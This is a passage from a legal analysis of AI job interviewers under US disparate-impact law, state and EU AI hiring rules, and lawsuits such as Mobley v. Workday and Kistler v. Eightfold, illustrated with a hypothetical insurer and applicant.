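The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to check its hiring results by race and change the process until the results even out. The Office regards this as intentional discrimination, even if the new process is neutral on its face. Since the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, it also forbids the government to pressure employers into doing so.

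The Office doesn't conclude that the statute itself is invalid. Instead, it reads Title VII as prohibiting only those practices whose unequal results suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. This would change what each side has to show:

| Step | Established approach | Office of Legal Counsel's approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The applicant proves that a particular practice causes the gap | The applicant must also give specific facts about the cause when filing the suit |
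| Justification | The employer proves that the practice is related to performance in the job | The practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful, and selection procedures count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
| Alternative | The applicant identifies a comparably effective practice with less impact | The alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and a debatable case fails |

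Under the Office's approach, the insurer would almost certainly win. A question about angry customers is obviously related to customer service, so the insurer wouldn't need a validation study. And the applicant could hardly ever prove that another scoring prompt was equally effective, because even with 300 hires the margin of error would be .06.

The opinion also attacks validation as the Guidelines define it. The Office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion validation, 19 for content validation and 25 for construct validation, and argues that this burden discourages employers from trying new methods. The complaint is reasonable, especially for small employers, but it supports simplifying the requirements more than presuming that an untested AI interviewer is job-related.

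Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a reply published on July 1 by a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang. They point out that Title VII has since 1964 prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't depend on motive. They say the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also say the Office relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and gave no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions.

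In September, Burrows (2026) also argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law protects people of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer can keep a job-related requirement if no less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows's example is a 2021 settlement with a trucking company that had rejected women because of a test, without evidence that the test was related to the job, although many of them had already done such work successfully. An employer like this can solve the problem by dropping the test, without preferring anyone by sex.

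Under current law, the former officials have the stronger case. The Office presumes that certain requirements are job-related, including high-school graduation and aptitude tests, which are very close to the requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That describes the company fairly, but the Court accepted the finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate and still ruled against it.

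The third step has a similar difficulty. The Office bases its demanding standard for alternatives partly on *Wards Cove*, which the Court decided on June 5, 1989, but the 1991 Act ties this step to the law as it stood the day before. The Office has an earlier source for much the same wording, but only four justices, less than a majority, joined that 1988 opinion.

How the Supreme Court would rule today is much less certain. In 2009 it left open whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it narrowed a provision of the Voting Rights Act that also prohibited certain discriminatory results, and the Office wants Title VII narrowed in the same way. Burrows and the other former officials reply that *Callais* concerned deliberate, race-based redistricting. Crowell & Moring expect more challenges to disparate-impact liability that use the Office's arguments,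 and an employer with an AI interviewer could bring one.

### What has changed for employers

Most of the change is in who enforces the law:

| | Before 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII's three steps | In force | In force |
| Private disparate-impact suits | Available | Available |
| EEOC action on disparate impact | Possible | Stopped |
| EEOC guidance on AI | Published | Withdrawn |
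| Uniform Guidelines | In force | Rescission pending |
| Ban on disparate treatment | In force | In force, and the EEOC's priority |

Law firms that advise employers mostly warn them not to read too much into the opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the EEOC won't find merit in disparate-impact claims or bring them, but applicants' lawyers can still bring them. Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact* describes the opinion as a statement of government policy that doesn't by itself change the law. These firms have little reason to exaggerate applicants' rights, though they earn money from cautious clients.

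Courts can disagree with the Office. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (National Women's Law Center, 2026) cites a March 2026 ruling in which a federal court in California rejected the Office's interpretation of the statute on funding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. That decision weakens the authority of both the Office's opinion and the Uniform Guidelines.

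An employer may now face more risk from the federal government over disparate treatment than over disparate impact. An AI interviewer that asks only women about childcare is as much a problem as before, and so is a model that favours women or Black applicants, as several did in the résumé experiments. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard than others when they sue for disparate treatment.

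The law is unsettled on when a model's preference counts as intentional discrimination by the employer. An employer that runs a paired test, finds a preference and keeps using the model would find it harder to deny intent than one that didn't know about the preference. That gives employers a reason not to test, but a weak one, because applicants' lawyers can run their own tests.

The opinion leaves open whether its reasoning applies to age discrimination, which a different statute covers. It doesn't examine disability law, so an employer whose AI interviewer misunderstands deaf applicants can't rely on the opinion as a defence.

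### Lawful ways to respond to a disparity

An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.72 can still keep the interview if it has good evidence of validity, from a job analysis, later performance data or both. The evidence must cover the version of the interviewer that produced the ratio. It should also cover the way the employer uses the scores, because scores that roughly predict performance don't justify every possible cut-off. The employer still has to consider alternatives, because validation satisfies only the second step.

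It can also drop or reword questions. Suppose most of the insurer's gap comes from a question that asks for an example "from a previous office job". Suppose also that Black applicants in the area are less likely to have worked in an office, and that the job doesn't require office experience. Asking for an example "from work or anywhere else" would let more people show the relevant skill. The insurer should make the change for every future applicant and then check that the new question still distinguishes good answers from poor ones.

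If the speech recognition is at fault, the employer can repair or replace it. Suppose people transcribe a sample of the recordings, and the same scoring program then passes 44% of Black applicants instead of 36%, and 51% of white applicants instead of 50%. The ratio of the pass rates rises from 0.72 to 0.86, and the gap between them falls from 14 percentage points to 7. Transcription would explain about half of the gap, and the insurer would have to look for the cause of the rest in the conversation, the scoring or the answers.

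The last option is to adopt an alternative that works as well and has less adverse impact. For the insurer, this might be the scoring prompt with the higher ratio or a fixed set of follow-up questions for everyone. An employer can compare scoring prompts on old transcripts, but it has to run new interviews to test different follow-ups.

The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change discriminatory if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance. But it also accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact can be evidence of discrimination. An employer could reasonably wonder how to adopt such an alternative without considering its impact.

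The safest course is to look for a fault and record it as the reason for the change. Finding that the software was dropping the word "not" from answers is a better reason than needing to reach a ratio of 0.80. Fixing such a fault is also more likely to improve the interview than lowering the cut-off until the ratio rises.

Lawyers often advise employers to run these analyses through counsel, so that attorney-client privilege may protect candid findings from disclosure to an opponent. National Law Review gives the same advice and warns against discarding validation records just because the government no longer requires them. Both suggestions are sensible for the employer. But privileged results are of little use to applicants or outside researchers, and if most employers keep their results privileged, the public will learn less about how AI interviewers perform.

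### Adjusting scores and the limit set by *Ricci*

The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The insurer therefore can't fix a disparity by adding 0.2 points to every Black applicant's score, or by passing women at 3.2 and men at 3.4, even if it has measured exactly how much the software underrates each group. It has to correct the cause instead. The ban refers to "tests", but an employer would be unwise to assume that this excludes scored interviews.

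The ban is harder to apply to changes inside a model. A scoring program that used each applicant's race to correct their score would clearly break it. Karvonen and Marks's method shifts the model's internal activity to the same midpoint for every candidate and doesn't require anyone's race or sex as an input. That looks more like redesigning the test than adjusting its results. The law on such methods is unsettled, and an employer would have a stronger legal position if it applied one before interviewing anybody.

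Timing was central to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued.

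The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the racial gap was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios weren't enough, because they related only to the first step. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

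The Court also rejected two milder remedies. The exams were weighted 60% written and 40% oral, and a 30% written, 70% oral weighting would have made more minority candidates eligible for promotion. The Court saw no evidence that the original weights were arbitrary and suggested that changing them could violate the ban on altering scores. It took a similar view of grouping close scores into bands after seeing the results. An employer that recalculates its AI interview scores with different weights until the ratio improves would take the same risk.

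But the Court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The best time to look for adverse impact is therefore during pilot interviews. If the insurer finds the gap before scoring real applicants, it can reword questions and compare scoring prompts without taking a result away from anyone.

If the courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's approach, the exception in *Ricci* would narrow too. An employer would be unlikely to have a strong basis for fearing liability if almost any plausible link to the job were a defence, so it would have less freedom to cancel results after finding a disparity, even if it doubted that the interview was valid.

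Suppose the insurer discovers halfway through a hiring campaign that its speech recognition has been garbling answers. A legally safer response is to correct every applicant's transcript and rescore everyone with the same rubric and cut-off. Rescoring only Black applicants, or cancelling the results because too few of them had passed, would be risky. The insurer could also let people who had already passed keep their places and add those who pass on the corrected transcripts, though the recruiters would then have more people to see.

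## State laws, European rules and lawsuits

Federal agencies no longer pursue employers over disparate impact, so the newer rules for AI interviewers come from states, the European Union and private lawsuits. Illinois, California, Colorado, Connecticut and the EU have adopted rules on AI in hiring. These rules mostly require employers to disclose their tools, keep records or offer human review. Unlike New York City's law, none of them requires employers to calculate impact ratios.

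### Telling candidates

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies when an employer asks applicants to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Beforehand, the employer must tell applicants about the AI, explain how it works and what general characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. The employer can't use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses, but doesn't have to offer that person another kind of interview. Ana spoke to a synthetic voice and wasn't on camera, so the Act wouldn't protect her.

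A 2026 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act is broader. Since January 1, an employer that uses AI in recruitment or hiring without giving notice commits a civil rights violation. The notice clause mentions only employees, which leaves some doubt about whether applicants must be notified. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the state drafted detailed rules on notices but had postponed them as of June. Employers therefore have to comply without official instructions on how to give notice.

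Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, replacing a 2024 AI act that never came into force. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including hiring. Employers will have to notify applicants before using such a tool and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The explanation could help Ana more than the notice, because it might reveal that she was rejected because of a garbled answer.

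The details could still change. Colorado's attorney general must complete more detailed rules before the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law.

From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to give a written notice that names the tool and describes its purpose, the personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Employers can skip the disclosure if a reasonable person would find it obvious that they were dealing with such a tool. This exception suits AI interviewers badly, because Ana can tell that she is talking to a machine but may not realise that a machine will also score her.

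Since August 2026, the EU has required providers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The EU postponed a separate duty to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay covers only the parts of the AI Act on high-risk systems, so employers shouldn't assume that every deadline has moved.

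### Testing for bias

California comes closest to rewarding employers for testing. Under its Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested its automated system for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.60 and changed nothing might therefore do worse in court than one that never tested, although either would be liable for unjustified adverse impact. Connecticut's law also lets courts consider evidence of testing.

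Under the Illinois video law, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis of videos to choose who gets an in-person interview must collect data on the race and ethnicity of the applicants who advanced, those who didn't and those it hired, and report it each year. The state then checks the data for signs of racial bias. An employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter take part in the decision.

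The EU AI Act classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Providers will have to check their training and testing data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty was to apply from August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model behind an AI interviewer could end its exemption, if that counts as a significant change.

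The same amendments widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help European employers, who often don't know their applicants' ethnicity and so can't compare how ethnic groups fare.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach an AI that only asks questions? | Does it require a test for adverse impact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
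| Illinois video-interview law | In force | Probably not | No, but some employers must report race data |
| Illinois human-rights amendment | In force | Probably | No |
| California civil-rights rules | In force | Arguably | No, but testing can count in court |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due January 1, 2027 | Doubtful | No |
| Connecticut SB5 | Due October 1, 2027 | Doubtful | No, but testing can count in court |
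| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Due December 2, 2027 | Probably | Bias checks on data, but no impact ratio |

Courts have barely interpreted these laws, so the entries on an AI that only asks questions are interpretations of the laws' wording. Illinois's amendment defines AI broadly enough to include a model that generates questions. California covers systems that help people make hiring decisions, which could include an AI interviewer that gathers the evidence. The Colorado and Connecticut laws apply only if the tool's output influences the decision, and an employer could argue that only the applicant's answers did. The EU exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people.

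Since February 2025, the EU has also banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants, so an AI interviewer that scored Ana's voice for enthusiasm would probably violate it.

### Keeping records and offering human review

California's rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Colorado requires three years, according to Particle's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The EU's postponed duties will require employers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Six months is a short time for validation, since an employer may need a year to find out how well its new staff perform.

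The Illinois video law, by contrast, requires employers to delete a recorded interview within 30 days of an applicant's request and to instruct anyone with a copy to do the same. Deletion protects the applicant's privacy but destroys the best evidence of what they said, so an applicant who thinks the software misheard an answer is better off asking for a correction first.

Colorado will also give people a right to human review and a right to correct wrong data. If an employer rejected 5,000 applicants and one in ten asked for a review, roughly the share who asked micro1 for feedback, staff would have 500 reviews to do. At half an hour each, those would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks for one person. Employers will be tempted to save time by having reviewers skim the AI's summary.

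European applicants already have some protection against automatic rejection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect people, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The AI Act's more detailed requirements for human oversight of hiring systems will take effect in December 2027.

### Liability for outcomes

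An Illinois amendment prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, so an applicant doesn't have to prove intent. Employers also can't use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. An employer could break this rule if its AI interviewer asks where applicants live, perhaps to check their commute, and the scoring program then marks down certain neighbourhoods.

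California's rules apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems. According to the rules, software that analyses tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability. The rules also count a company as an employer's agent if it recruits or screens applicants on the employer's behalf, including through software.

Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops this duty. Before the repeal, xAI had sued to block the old act. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, xAI argued that requiring AI systems to avoid unequal impact forced developers to express the state's views. The federal Justice Department joined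 the suit, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. The court suspended the case in April without ruling on the argument, so opponents could try it against Illinois's law.

### Mobley v. Workday and vendor liability

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a recruitment software vendor, although most discrimination law is aimed at employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that employers rejected every application. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. No court has found that the software discriminates. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes Workday's reply that its technology looks only at job qualifications.

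Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it some of the work of rejecting applicants (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At that stage, she had to assume that the allegations were true. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of supporting facts.

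Lin illustrated the need for vendor liability with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. Nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor were liable as the employers' agent.

She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email service that delivers the rejections is an agent, because their products don't take part in deciding whom to hire.

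The theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring, and Lin relied partly on the absence of tight control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough, even if employers rarely use it. They can switch off features, audit and override the results, or end the contract. This argument is only partly convincing, because a spreadsheet's user has much the same control. The work that employers allegedly gave Workday is a stronger reason to treat it differently from a spreadsheet.

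Chang is more persuasive in arguing that the theory still holds after the withdrawal of the EEOC's AI guidance. Congress didn't define "agent", and courts give undefined terms like this their ordinary common-law meaning, so the theory never depended on the guidance.

### The collective action on age

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the court said they shared the central question of whether Workday's AI disadvantaged older applicants. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, but it had told the court that one of its features rates how well applicants' skills match a job, from "strong" to "low".

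The case involves about 1.1 billion applications, which Chang describes as processed and Sellers as rejected. Many people will have sent several. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. The certification is preliminary, so after both sides have gathered evidence, Workday can ask the court to break up the group and make each person sue separately.

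### The 2026 rulings

On March 6, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims based on age. Bussing called the result unsurprising in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held the opposite, so the claim is vulnerable on appeal. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

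A June 22 ruling may matter more to vendors. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that the plaintiffs can use California law even if the applicants live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct without proof that its customers are liable too.

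Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave. An AI interviewer could receive many more of these signs than a résumé screener, because applicants explain gaps in their work history when asked.

The plaintiffs lost an important dispute over evidence in May. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it controlled the data, although some customers had told them to get it from Workday.

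An applicant suing an AI interviewer's vendor could have the same trouble getting transcripts and scores. Claiming the privilege can also hurt the company, because a vendor that wants a California court to give it credit for testing will probably have to reveal the tests.

### How far the agency theory reaches interviews

If courts uphold the agency theory, a vendor whose AI both interviews and scores applicants is at least as exposed to liability as Workday, because interviewing is a traditional hiring function and the score helps determine who advances.

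A vendor whose AI only asks questions is harder to classify. Software that records answers to fixed questions resembles Lin's email service. An AI that composes follow-ups can give one applicant a second chance and deny it to another, but it doesn't recommend or reject anyone. If it can end an interview because the applicant fails a requirement, it takes part in the decision. California's definition of an agent includes companies that recruit for an employer, which gives applicants there a better argument that the vendor is an agent.

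Interviews may also be harder to challenge collectively, because each employer has its own questions and rubric. A fault in a component that employers share, such as a vendor's speech recognition, would be easier to prove for everyone. If the software misheard one accent, applicants to different employers could rely on the same evidence.

Employers would remain liable for their own hiring even if Mobley won. A win might lead vendors to test their products more thoroughly, since they could no longer leave the legal risk to their customers. Bussing suspects that Workday is working towards a settlement, which would leave open whether vendors are liable.

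### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a score

In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, applicants are suing over secrecy rather than discrimination. Eightfold sells software that scores how well applicants fit a job. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' argument that this "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that also governs the background checks employers buy.

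The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled personal data without proper disclosure or consent and gave applicants labels such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold denies scraping social media. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

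If an interview score were a consumer report, the insurer would need Ana's written permission before getting one from its vendor. Before rejecting her because of the score, the insurer would have to give her a copy and time to respond. She could then discover that the transcript described her as hanging up on a customer, and dispute it. Damages for wilful violations run from $100 to $1,000 per person, so a vendor that wilfully violated the law for 10,000 applicants could owe between $1 million and $10 million.

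Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the theory gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts to making subjective assessments. An interview score for composure or problem-solving is clearly an assessment. But the Act exempts reports that contain only a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person, which Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* identifies as a possible defence. An interview vendor could say that its AI spoke to Ana itself and reported what happened.

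That defence would be strongest for a vendor that passes on only a transcript. It would be weaker if the software combined Ana's answers with outside data, such as her online profiles. A score based on the interview alone falls in between, because a court would have to decide whether a prediction about Ana is still a report of the vendor's experience with her.

### Lawsuits over interviews

*Mobley* and *Kistler* both concern software that screens applications. D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue concerns a recorded interview, and her lawyers filed it with government agencies instead of a court.

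In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that CVS, the pharmacy chain, had used software to analyse his facial expressions in a recorded interview for signs of honesty. He argued that this was an illegal lie-detector test under Massachusetts law. A federal judge let the claim go ahead in 2024, but the parties later settled, so no court decided whether the applicant was right. An employer whose AI interviewer rated applicants' honesty from their voices could face the same claim in Massachusetts.
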